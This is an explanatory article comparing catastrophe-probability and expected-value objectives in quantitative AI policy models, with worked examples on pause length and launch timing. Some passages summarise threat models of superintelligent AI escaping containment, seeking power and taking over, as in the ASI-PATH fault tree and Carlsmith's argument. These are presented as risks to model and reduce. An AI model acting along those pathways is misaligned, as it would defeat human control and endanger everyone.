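# Catastrophe probability or expected value as the objective of AI policy models

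## What does an AI policy model optimise?

An AI policy model is a quantitative description of how decisions about advanced artificial intelligence lead to good or bad outcomes. Analysts use such models to compare policies such as pausing development for some years, speeding it up, or spending more on making it safe. Each model combines an account of cause and effect, which gives the probability of each outcome under each policy, with an objective, which is a rule for scoring the outcomes. Some models minimise the probability of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally irreversible loss. Others maximise expected value, which is the probability-weighted average of how good every outcome is, including the cures and income that people lose if AI comes late. Analysts who agree on every probability can still recommend opposite policies if they score the outcomes differently.

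### Influence diagrams

Decision analysts usually draw such a problem as an influence diagram, a graph with three kinds of node. *An Anytime Algorithm for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Horsch and Poole, 1998) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy a particular car. Decision nodes hold the buyer's choices, which are what tests to run and whether to buy. Chance nodes hold uncertain things the buyer cannot control, such as the car's real condition. The value node holds a number for how good each possible outcome is. Arrows show what depends on what, and an arrow into a decision node marks something the buyer will know before choosing. The best policy has the highest expected value, the average of the numbers in the value node, each weighted by its probability.

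A model's recommendations depend heavily on what its value node scores. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019), which credits the method to Howard and Matheson (1984), describes a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The system cannot observe the person's physical activity, only a step count from a fitness tracker, and its value node scores fitness. If the value node scored enjoyment of food instead, the same step count could lead to a different recommendation.

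### A small example

Suppose a government controls the launch of a powerful AI system and has three options: launch now, spend a year on intensive safety research and then launch, or pause for ten years. Two chance nodes represent whether safety research works in time and whether catastrophe follows. The probabilities are invented. Research has a 20 percent chance of working in time if the government launches now, 60 percent if it spends a year on safety research and 80 percent if it pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if the research works and 20 percent if it fails.

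The chance of catastrophe from an immediate launch is therefore 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.164, or 16.4 percent. The same calculation gives 9.2 percent for safety spending and 5.6 percent for the pause.

The model doesn't yet provide advice because its value node is still empty. We could assign 0 to catastrophe and 1 to everything else. Or we could keep 0 for catastrophe but give the good outcomes different values: 100 for a successful launch now, 98 for one after a year of costly research, and 90 for one after a ten-year pause. The value after the pause is lower because many people will have died of diseases that the system could have helped to cure.

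| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Expected score, 0 or 1 | Score if all goes well | Expected score, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 16.4% | 0.836 | 100 | 83.6 |
| Spend on safety | 9.2% | 0.908 | 98 | 89.0 |
| Pause ten years | 5.6% | 0.944 | 90 | 85.0 |

The pause ranks first with the 0-or-1 scores, but second to safety spending with the graded scores. The diagram and its probabilities are the same in both cases.

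The 0-or-1 column is a catastrophe-probability objective, a value node that scores only whether a catastrophe happens. The graded column is an expected-value objective, a value node that scores how good each outcome is and averages those scores, weighted by probability.

### Minimising catastrophe as expected utility

These names suggest two different methods of reasoning, one about risk and one about value. The arithmetic is in fact the same. Decision theorists call the numbers in a value node utilities. Write p(d) for the probability of catastrophe under decision d. With a utility of 0 for catastrophe and 1 for everything else, the expected utility of d is

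p(d) × 0 + (1 − p(d)) × 1 = 1 − p(d).

Minimising the probability of catastrophe is a case of maximising expected utility. If every catastrophe has utility 0 and every other outcome has utility 1, the expected utility of a decision d is 1 − p(d), where p(d) is the probability of catastrophe under d. The decision that makes 1 − p(d) largest also makes p(d) smallest. Any other two numbers would rank decisions the same way, as long as every catastrophe gets the lower number and every other outcome gets the higher one.

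That utility function treats all outcomes without catastrophe as equally good, so a safe launch this year scores the same as a safe launch in five hundred years, or as no launch if the world survives without one. It also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Someone who becomes convinced that extinction is a million times worse than they had thought has no reason, under this objective, to rank policies differently.

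Finance has a close parallel in investors who want only to maximise the chance that their wealth reaches a fixed target by a fixed date. According to *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013), their best strategy is essentially all-or-nothing. For these investors, ending a dollar short of the target is as bad as ending with nothing, and there is no benefit in exceeding it. Few people would manage a pension this way, though it may suit someone who needs an exact sum for an operation and has no use for less.

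Maximising expected utility can also be expressed as maximising a probability. *Utility-Probability Duality* cites Bordley and LiCalzi's 2000 result that choosing the action most likely to meet an uncertain target is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Horsch and Poole compute expected value in a similar way, by rescaling the value function and turning the value node into a chance node with two outcomes, so that a high value becomes a high probability. In the example above, a score of 90 for a successful pause becomes a 90 percent chance of "success" once the pause has ended safely. The pause's overall chance of success is then 0.944 × 0.90, or about 0.85, which is its graded score divided by 100.

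Minimising the probability of catastrophe and maximising expected value both rely on probabilities and values, so an analyst cannot defend the first merely by saying that probabilities are more rigorous than values. The dispute is about which utility function is right. One practical guide in this dispute is Nick Bostrom's maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. A risk ceiling, by contrast, sets a fixed limit on catastrophe risk within which policymakers pursue some other aim.

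### What goes into a graded value node

An analyst who gives the good outcomes different scores must take a position on several matters that the 0-or-1 utility leaves out. Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe at the launch of advanced AI, which waiting can reduce. Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe from other sources, such as nuclear war, while the launch is delayed. Foregone benefits are the health, lifespan, income and other goods that people lose because AI arrives later or never.

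Background risk matters even to someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe. If the example includes a background risk of 0.5 percent a year that a launch would end, the pause carries a total risk of 10.2 percent, against 9.7 percent for the year of safety research, and the catastrophe-probability objective no longer favours the pause. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, argue more generally that the decision to launch a superintelligent AI depends partly on how risky it would be not to launch, because a safe system might prevent other catastrophes.

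The pure discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of welfare only because it comes later. The couple would be discounting in this sense if they cared less about a happy week next year than about an equally happy week now, even if they could earn no interest and were sure they would live to enjoy it. At 1 percent a year, welfare a century away counts for about 37 percent of its full weight. Baum and Barrett's formula for expected value includes a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each outcome, place and time, but they set every factor to 1, which means no discounting.

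An analyst must also decide whose welfare counts. The couple may later have children, who will never exist if a crash kills the couple first. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, so those possible children give the couple no extra reason to drive carefully. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on the choice. Baum and Barrett recount that President Kennedy, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, told a friend that such decisions would be easy if not for the people who had not yet lived.

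Taken to its limit, the impersonal view leads to longtermist weighting, a value node in which the welfare of very distant generations counts fully or nearly so. The stakes are then enormous, since by Baum and Barrett's figures the Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years. But *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that the interests of people now alive are enough to justify far greater government efforts against catastrophe, since billions of them might die in one.

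### How published models score outcomes

Early models of AI risk mostly estimate only the probability of catastrophe. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), for example, presents ASI-PATH, a model that maps how an artificial superintelligence (an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects) could seize control and cause disaster. The paper does not specify what counts as a major global catastrophe, beyond assuming that losing control to a superintelligence is not one in itself.

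The core of ASI-PATH is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted "top event" and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. The top event here is a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. It requires six conditions to hold together:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- someone builds an AI that can start the process;
- containment fails;
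- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum add interventions to the tree as decision nodes, with arrows to the failures they might prevent. The interventions are review boards for risky research, support for safety research, the enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. The model has no value node, and it has no numerical probabilities because every variable is either true or false, so it cannot yet be used to rank the interventions. Its structure still suggests a catastrophe-probability objective, because the only effects it includes for an intervention are those on the routes to the top event.

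Barrett and Baum note in their text that demanding a mathematical proof of safety could delay a launch, and that a good outcome from superintelligence could matter as much as a catastrophe. They say much of their model would extend easily to good outcomes. But their diagram has no place to enter the benefits lost through a delay. Likewise, a nuclear industry fault tree whose top event is damage to a reactor core doesn't include the electricity the reactor generates.

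A later model, built by the MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) in the software Analytica, is an interactive influence diagram of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for AI catastrophe. Carlsmith broke the argument into six propositions, which run from the feasibility of building power-seeking systems, through the difficulty of aligning them, to a takeover and its consequences. Users enter a probability for each proposition, given the ones before it, and the software multiplies them. Carlsmith's own estimates give about 5 percent. Users can also blend in broader considerations, such as the poor record of long-range forecasts. The final output is again a probability of existential catastrophe, with no value node after it. Users can test a policy by lowering one of the six inputs and watching the output fall, but the calculation doesn't include the policy's downsides.

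The model's builders let each of Carlsmith's estimates vary to reflect how far experts disagree. As they widened the spread, the median probability of catastrophe fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the mean hardly changed. This matters to anyone who later adds a value node, because expected utility depends on the mean. The lower median therefore gives a policymaker with a 0-or-1 utility no reason to be less concerned.

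Modellers may deliberately leave out a full valuation. In *Value of GCR Information* (2017), Barrett notes that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. He also doubts that the usual practice of assigning a dollar value to each life makes sense at that scale. So he ranks options by how much catastrophe risk they remove per unit of cost.

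Baum and Barrett start instead from expected value and reach a similar formula. They divide the expected harm that an action prevents by its cost. The severity of catastrophe multiplies every action's result equally, so it cancels when they compare two actions. If one programme removes one percentage point of risk for 1 billion dollars and another removes two points for 4 billion, the first prevents more expected harm per dollar, however bad a catastrophe would be. This is a sound way to allocate a fixed budget, but it cannot settle how large the budget should be, or whether removing a point of risk is worth a decade's delay, because those answers depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, accepts this when he discusses restrictions on AI. He writes that they could deprive society of many benefits, and that judging them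 can require weighing catastrophic risk against other values.

Researchers still disagree about what a model should report. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on which structure best suits each class of AI risk, whether fault trees, Bayesian networks (graphs of chance nodes alone), influence diagrams or something else. They expect such models to estimate, among other things, the probability that a system exceeds a set level of harm within a set time, which again leaves out benefits. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to convert written arguments such as Carlsmith's into Bayesian networks for testing policies. He concluded that even perfect communication would leave deep disagreements about values and acceptable risk.

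Two papers from November 2026 model the timing of a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) searches over possible pauses and picks the start date with the lowest global probability of catastrophe, so its objective is catastrophe probability alone. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead reports both the probability of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the benefits, which he measures by the value of AI services to customers. In his main scenario, doing safety research before developing stronger systems leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. Gan does not convert one quantity into the other, so a reader who wants a single recommendation has to decide how to weigh them.

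## When do the two objectives give opposite advice?

A small model is enough to show which few quantities determine whether the catastrophe-probability and expected-value objectives lead to different policies.

### A five-year pause

Suppose a government can allow the launch of a superintelligent AI today or after a five-year pause. The transition risk is 10 percent today and 5 percent after the pause, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. Until a successful launch, there is also a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. The average person alive today has 40 years left without the AI and 1,400 after a successful launch, which is roughly the life expectancy of someone who permanently keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Both life expectancies come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). The other figures are illustrative.

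Launching today carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. With the pause, humanity has a 99.5 percent chance, or exp(−0.005), of surviving five years of background risk, and then a 95 percent chance of surviving the launch. The product is 94.5 percent, so the total risk of extinction is about 5.5 percent and the pause is much safer. It would still be slightly safer if five years of work reduced the transition risk by only half a percentage point.

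The same two policies also differ in the expected years of life they give a person alive today. Launching today gives 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years. For the pause, an average of 40 remaining years, which already allows for background risk, corresponds to a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, if the rate stays constant. A person then has an 88.2 percent chance of living through the pause, and on average lives 4.7 of its five years. The total is 4.7 + 0.882 × 0.95 × 1,400, or about 1,178 years. The pause therefore reduces each living person's expected years of life by about 82.

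| | Launch now | Pause five years |
|---|---|---|
| Transition risk | 10% | 5% |
| Total extinction risk | 10% | 5.5% |
| Expected life-years if success gives 1,400 years | 1,260 | 1,178 |
| Expected life-years if success gives 60 years | 54 | 55 |

The objectives disagree because humanity can wait much more safely than any one person can. Someone alive today has a 90 percent chance of surviving to see the world after a successful launch if it happens now, and an 84 percent chance if it happens in five years. Almost 12 percent of people die during the pause, nearly all from ordinary causes, while the pause lowers the transition risk by only 5 percentage points. Even a pause that made the AI perfectly safe would give a person fewer expected years of life than launching now, 1,240 compared with 1,260.

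The advice also depends on how long people live after a successful launch. If they live 60 years instead of 1,400, the pause has both a lower probability of catastrophe and a higher expected value, at 55 years against 54 for launching now. Launching now then means risking 40 years to gain 20, and the years a person is sure to live during the pause are a meaningful share of their life expectancy. Both objectives favour this pause whenever post-launch life is shorter than about 76 years.

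The two objectives can also both favor launching at once. With 1,400 years at stake, this happens when the background risk is above about 1.1 percent a year, because humanity then loses more to other dangers during the pause than it gains from a safer launch. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if AI risk is high relative to all other existential risk, and tends to raise it if AI risk is relatively low. But the effect also depends on how much of the AI risk the delay removes. If the transition risk were 10 percent today and still 10 percent in five years, any delay would add to the total risk, however small the background risk. The paper also warns that AI risk could increase because of war or a hardware overhang, which is a stock of computing power that lets AI advance suddenly once developers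 use it.

### Finding the best launch date

A government that can pause for five years can also pause for two or for thirty, so the model ought to find the best length. Suppose that safety work lowers the transition risk by a constant proportion each year. If the risk today is p0, the risk at a launch t years from now is

p(t) = p0 · exp(−rt),

where r is the rate of safety progress. A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to r = 0.105.

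Two further parameters, h and k, describe the objective. The value of a successful launch falls at a yearly rate h as the launch is delayed, for instance because people die before they can benefit or because the model discounts later welfare. The value of one year of life before the launch is k, expressed as a fraction of the value of a successful launch today.

Consider waiting one more year when the risk stands at p. Safety work removes about r × p of risk during the year, and people get another year of ordinary life, worth k. Against this, the value of the launch shrinks by h. That loss matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so its expected size is h × (1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as

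rp + k > h(1 − p).

Since p keeps falling, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. If they ever become equal, they do so only once, at

p* = (h − k) / (r + h).

This p* is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the objective still recommends going ahead. The remaining step is to find when the risk comes down to it. Setting p0 · exp(−rt) equal to p* and solving for t gives the best launch date:

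t* = (1/r) · ln[ p0(r + h) / (h − k) ].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, today's risk is already at or below the cutoff, and the best time to launch is now. If h is no bigger than k, waiting another year never causes a net loss, so the best policy is never to launch.

Calculus gives the same answer. The expected value of a launch at date t is

(k/h)(1 − exp(−ht)) + exp(−ht)(1 − p(t)),

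where the first term is the value of life before the launch and the second is the value of the launch itself, and this sum peaks at t*. Bostrom derives the formula for life-years, but nothing in the algebra is special to them. An analyst with another objective can put in a different h and k.

### The same risks under seven value nodes

The table below applies the formula to an AI whose transition risk is 20 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year. These inputs are also illustrative. The rows differ only in what the value node scores and how much background risk or discounting is included.

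| What the value node scores | h | k | Risk cutoff | Best launch date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe only | 0 | 0 | 0% | Never |
| Total extinction, 0.1% background risk | 0.001 | 0 | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Total extinction, 1% background risk | 0.01 | 0 | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Life-years of people alive today | 0.025 | 0.0007 | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Impersonal welfare, 3% discounting | 0.031 | 0.003 | 20.5% | Now |
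| Impersonal welfare, 1% discounting | 0.011 | 0.001 | 8.6% | 8 years |
| Impersonal welfare, 0.1% discounting | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 1.8% | 23 years |

For an analyst who scores only AI catastrophe, h is zero because nothing that happens during the wait affects the score. In the model, another year of waiting always makes the AI a little safer, so waiting is always better than launching, even if the risk has fallen to one in a billion.

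If the objective is to minimize the probability of total extinction, h equals the background risk, and k is zero because years lived before the launch have no value in themselves. At a background risk of 0.1 percent, the government should wait 29 years, until the transition risk is just under 1 percent. Each tenfold reduction in background risk adds only about 22 years to the wait.

For the life-years of people alive today, h is the death rate, 1/40, and k is 1/1,400. The bracket equals 0.2 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives two thirds of a year, or 8 months.

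The impersonal rows leave out the 2.5 percent death rate, because on the impersonal view a death during the wait doesn't by itself reduce total welfare if a birth replaces it. In these rows, h is therefore the pure discount rate plus a background risk of 0.1 percent. The rows also assume that life is ten times better after a successful launch and that society then lasts indefinitely at a constant size. At a discount rate of 3 percent, an endless stream of ordinary years is worth 1/0.03, or about 33 ordinary years. A stream ten times as good is worth about 333, so one ordinary year is worth 0.003 of the value of success.

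The best launch date therefore depends heavily on k, which discussions of discounting rarely dwell on. If life after the launch were only twice as good as life now, the best date at 3 percent discounting would move from today to 5 years from now. If it were no better, the best date would be 31 years away, because a year of waiting would be as good as the post-launch year it delays, and background risk would be the only drawback of waiting. Even with the tenfold improvement, the "now" in the table is a close call, since the 20 percent risk is barely below the 20.5 percent cutoff.

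Missing the best launch date matters much more in some cases than in others. For people alive today, waiting the recommended 8 months instead of launching at once adds less than one year to an expectation of about 1,120 years, so the two options are almost equally good by this measure. The exact date also matters little if the objective is to minimize total extinction risk and the background risk is 0.1 percent. The total risk is then 3.8 percent at the best date, 29 years, compared with 4.4 percent at 20 years and 4.2 percent at 40.

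Following the wrong objective leads to far larger losses. If the government launches after 8 months, the total risk of extinction is 18.7 percent. If it waits 29 years, that risk falls to 3.8 percent, but the expected life-years of a person alive today fall from 1,121 to 692, and about half of the people alive today die before the launch. No date in between satisfies both objectives. For example, a launch after ten years carries a 7.9 percent risk of extinction, about twice the minimum, and still gives people alive today far fewer expected life-years than an early launch.

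### Binder's model of deployment

The extinction version of the formula comes from a model that Binder published in 2021. Bostrom sums it up as a minimalist model that trades the background risk that builds up over time against the one-off risk of superintelligence. It rests on three assumptions:

- humanity faces some rate of extinction from other causes for as long as it waits;
- it can build a superintelligent system whenever it likes, and the system is either aligned, in which case humanity achieves its full potential, or unaligned, in which case humanity goes extinct;
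- the only aim is to maximise the probability of the good outcome.

The third assumption amounts to setting utility to either 0 or 1 and treating any pleasure or suffering before the outcome as negligible, so k is zero. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction. The assumption that an attempt to build the system always works is not strictly necessary, because a failed attempt that loses little leaves the decision unchanged.

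Binder finds that humanity should wait as long as the proportional growth rate of the chance of an aligned system exceeds the background rate of extinction, and should launch when the two rates are equal. If transition risk falls by 10 percent a year and background risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should launch once transition risk falls to about 1 percent. This cutoff rises quickly with background risk, so a transition risk of several percent can be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

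A more surprising result is that humanity should always launch eventually, however dangerous the system, provided the background risk never drops below some fixed level. A later launch can succeed only if humanity survives until then, so its chance of success can't exceed the chance of surviving that long. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned and the background risk is a constant 0.1 percent a year. Humanity's chance of surviving 2,300 years is then about 10 percent, so waiting longer than that must be worse than launching today. The argument fails if background risk can fall towards zero, as it might if people settled other planets or got rid of their most dangerous weapons. Anyone who expects that has a reason to wait that the constant-risk model leaves out.

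Binder also considers actors who care about their own survival more than humanity's. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher yearly risk than humanity does, because many wars that would destroy the government would leave survivors elsewhere. If it puts its own risk at 1 percent a year, its cutoff is about 9 percent, roughly nine times the best cutoff for humanity at a background risk of 0.1 percent. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could raise existential risk by making a launch acceptable to such a government while the launch is still too dangerous for everyone else.

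However, if the risk was falling steadily anyway, the government would soon have launched at 9 percent, so a technique that lets it launch today at 6 percent makes the world safer. The technique does harm only if something would otherwise have held the government back for longer, such as a more cautious rival that was going to launch first.

Another limitation is that the rule compares only this year with next year. If safety progress stalls for a decade and then speeds up, following the rule can lead to a launch during the stall, even though waiting for the later progress would be better. The formula for t* avoids this problem only because it assumes a constant r.

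### How the rate of safety progress changes the disagreement

All the dates in the table assume that risk falls by 10 percent a year. Nobody has measured the true rate, which largely determines how far apart the two objectives' dates are.

Gan uses a much faster rate. In his main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent, or about 64 percent over a year. He fitted this figure to an example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development to minimise existential risk. The example supposes a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These are hypothetical judgements, so Gan's rate shows what they would imply, not that safety research works this well.

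The next table keeps the initial transition risk at 20 percent and background risk at 0.1 percent, and varies only the speed of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Best date for avoiding extinction | Best date for life-years of people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 years | Now |
| 10% | 29 years | 8 months |
| 64% | 5 years | 2 years |

If safety research progresses slowly, the pause that minimises the probability of extinction is about a lifetime longer than the one that maximises expected value for people alive today. Each small improvement in safety lowers the risk of extinction, and waiting for it does little harm by that measure, but most people alive today would die before the improvements amounted to much. If research progresses quickly, both objectives favour a pause of a few years, and the lengths differ by three years. People with different objectives therefore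 have more reason to agree on a short pause the more optimistic they are about safety research.

Gan also drops the assumption that waiting is equally dangerous at every stage. His model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. A pause during this period stops the development of stronger systems, but existing systems stay in use and could still escape control, so the danger of waiting depends on when the pause begins.

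To assess a one-month pause, Gan adapts the condition that Binder and Bostrom use. He measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H), so a 75 percent probability is an H of 1.386. At the start of the period, a month's pause produces knowledge that reduces the remaining hazard by about 0.119, while the system already running adds about 0.002, for a net reduction of 0.117. As the months pass, the running system becomes more dangerous and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. If the developer resumes the same path after the pause, a pause that begins after month 15.9 makes catastrophe more likely, so even someone who cares only about the probability of catastrophe should oppose it.

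The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view of timing. It most wants to slow down late in the process, when going too fast is riskier and smarter AI systems can help with safety research, which makes each month more valuable. Gan's model can accommodate part of this argument. In a variant where safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn at the start goes out of date by the end, the best starting point for a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. A pause starting then cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 27 percent, while one at the beginning cuts it to 30 percent. Higher productivity alone does not move the best starting point, and obsolescence alone moves it by only about two months. The dispute is about facts, chiefly how well today's safety research will carry over to later systems and how dangerous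 those systems are during a pause, so both sides could hold the same objective and still disagree.

### The yearly cost of waiting

An analyst can also use the launch-date formula in reverse, to find the yearly loss from waiting that would make a proposed delay optimal. If we ignore the small value of k, a five-year pause is optimal for the AI whose 20 percent transition risk falls by 10 percent a year when each year of waiting destroys about 1.4 percent of the value of a successful launch. For a twenty-year pause, the figure is about 0.26 percent. Anyone who thinks a particular length of pause is right implicitly accepts some such number, even if they have never thought about discount rates or population ethics.

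An analyst's objective alone doesn't determine which launch date they recommend. Two analysts may both want to minimise the chance of extinction and yet recommend launches 21 years apart, because one assumes a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and the other 1 percent. An analyst who counts only extinction and assumes 1 percent background risk recommends a launch in 8 years, and so does one who counts everybody's welfare and discounts it at 1 percent a year. In both of their models, a year's delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent, after allowing for the ordinary life that people enjoy in the meantime. Given the same forecast of how quickly AI becomes safer, choosing an objective amounts to choosing how much value is lost with each year of waiting.

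## When is it right to minimise the probability of catastrophe?

If a year's delay lost almost no value, minimising the probability of catastrophe and maximising expected value would lead to nearly the same policy. The best-known argument that delay loses so little comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper about technological progress and space settlement.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

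Bostrom starts with the opposite idea, that delay causes an enormous loss. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could draw 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating one human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ people at once, so delaying its settlement by a century would lose about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that anyone could live inside a computer, Bostrom repeats the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

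Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to progress as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would destroy entirely.

If the future lasts T years and every year is equally good, a delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of the future's value, while removing one percentage point of extinction risk gains 0.01 of it. The two are equal when D = 0.01 × T, which is 10 million years if T is a billion years. Population size doesn't affect the answer, because a larger population increases the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion.

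This does not mean that anyone should wait 10 million years for a superintelligent AI, since safety work would have removed nearly all the risk it could long before then. In the earlier example, the AI's 20 percent transition risk falls by 10 percent a year. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, launching in 29 years minimises the total risk of extinction. A billion-year future adds only one billionth to h, the yearly loss from waiting, which brings the best launch date forward by about five minutes. Without background risk, that billionth would be the only reason to launch, and the best date would be 160 years away.

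Discounting changes the comparison much more. Bostrom allows that delay would still waste an enormous amount of value under some discounting, but his exchange rate between risk and delay depends heavily on the discount rate. At a pure discount rate of 1 percent a year, each year of delay loses about 1 percent of the future's value, however many galaxies that future includes, so cutting risk by one percentage point justifies about one year's delay instead of 10 million. At 0.1 percent, it justifies about ten years.

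The argument also assumes that possible future people count morally. Bostrom says in the same paper that a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because this view requires weighing people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe.

### What maxipok leaves out

Bostrom proposed maxipok in 2002 and restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The rule is that anyone acting for the good of all, without favouring anyone, should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A permanent world dictatorship could therefore qualify even if nobody died when it took over. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb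 "at best".

To see when the rule agrees with expected value, we can split a policy's effect in two, as MacAskill and Assadi (2026) do in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, and K the average value of the future if none does. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, expected value is P × K. Choosing policy x over a baseline b changes it by

[P(x) − P(b)] · K(b) + P(x) · [K(x) − K(b)].

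MacAskill and Assadi call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. Maxipok takes account of existential impact alone.

Minimising the probability of catastrophe and maximising expected value favour different choices for the government that could launch now, spend a year on safety research or pause for ten years. Launching now gave an 83.6 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, with success valued at 100. A year of research gave a 90.8 percent chance, with success valued at 98, and a ten-year pause gave a 94.4 percent chance, with success valued at 90.

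| Compared with launching now | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of safety research | +7.2 | −1.8 | +5.4 |
| Ten-year pause | +10.8 | −9.4 | +1.4 |

The pause lowers the probability of catastrophe more, but deaths during the wait make success less valuable, which offsets most of that gain.

Maxipok is sure to match expected value if K is the same under every policy. This happens when the future is long, the analyst discounts it very little, and policies don't affect how good life is for those who survive. If either of the first two conditions fails, delay reduces K. The third holds automatically if outcomes are close to all-or-nothing, because every future without a catastrophe then has nearly the same value. The formula also assumes that all catastrophes are equally bad. If some are worse than others, a policy can do good by making a catastrophe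 milder, but maxipok doesn't count this benefit.

K need not be exactly constant. A safer policy still has the higher expected value as long as its P × K is larger. For instance, a policy that doubles the chance of survival has the higher expected value unless K falls by half or more. For small changes, a 1 percent increase in the chance of survival offsets a fall of about 1 percent in K.

### A case where the safer policy is worse

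MacAskill and Assadi give an example that exceeds that limit. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all future times. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice, but expected value is higher without it (0.99 compared with 0.95, taking the best case as 1). The world government would raise expected value only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of risk.

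A pause in AI development can fail the same test. In the earlier example, a five-year pause raised humanity's chance of avoiding extinction from 90 to 94.5 percent. An analyst who gives the far future full weight should accept the pause as long as it makes the future no more than 4.8 percent worse. If governments could enforce it only through surveillance that became permanent and made all later life 6 percent worse, the pause would reduce expected value. But a pause can also raise K. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that delaying advanced AI could give people more time to deliberate before making irreversible decisions, in which case the pause is worth more than its effect on risk alone would imply.

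Beckstead made the general objection years earlier, in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but argued that this is no special reason to favour reducing existential risk over other actions that might affect that potential.

### Are futures all-or-nothing?

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call the first case Dichotomy. It holds if nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero value and one at some high value, and if nothing we do can move the future outside them. MacAskill and Assadi consider three possible reasons to believe Dichotomy.

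Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. On this view, a society good enough to reach 1 percent of possible value would go on to reach perhaps 90 percent. An economic argument supports the same conclusion. People benefit less and less from spending more on themselves, but the satisfaction of doing good may not diminish in the same way. Very rich future people might therefore devote almost everything to doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly.

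MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes don't fade either. People might want to live as long as possible, and if many people each want to be the richest, their contest has no natural end. Others might spend their wealth on mistaken ideals, for example by building endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid any argument that could change his mind.

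Value might also have an upper limit. Most people would probably say that a restored Earth with a hundred billion free and happy people, and little suffering among humans or animals, has a good share of the value of the best possible world. If no future can be much better than that, nearly any decent civilisation that survives will come close to the maximum. But this argument works only if the limit is low enough for most futures to approach it and high enough that the present world doesn't.

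A limit on how good the future can be also creates a problem if there is no limit on how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi think there is none, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. They estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If Earth's solar system alone can come close to the greatest possible good, even a chance of slightly more than one in 10²² that someone fills all those systems with suffering would make humanity's survival bad on average. An analyst who accepted this conclusion would have no reason to adopt maxipok.

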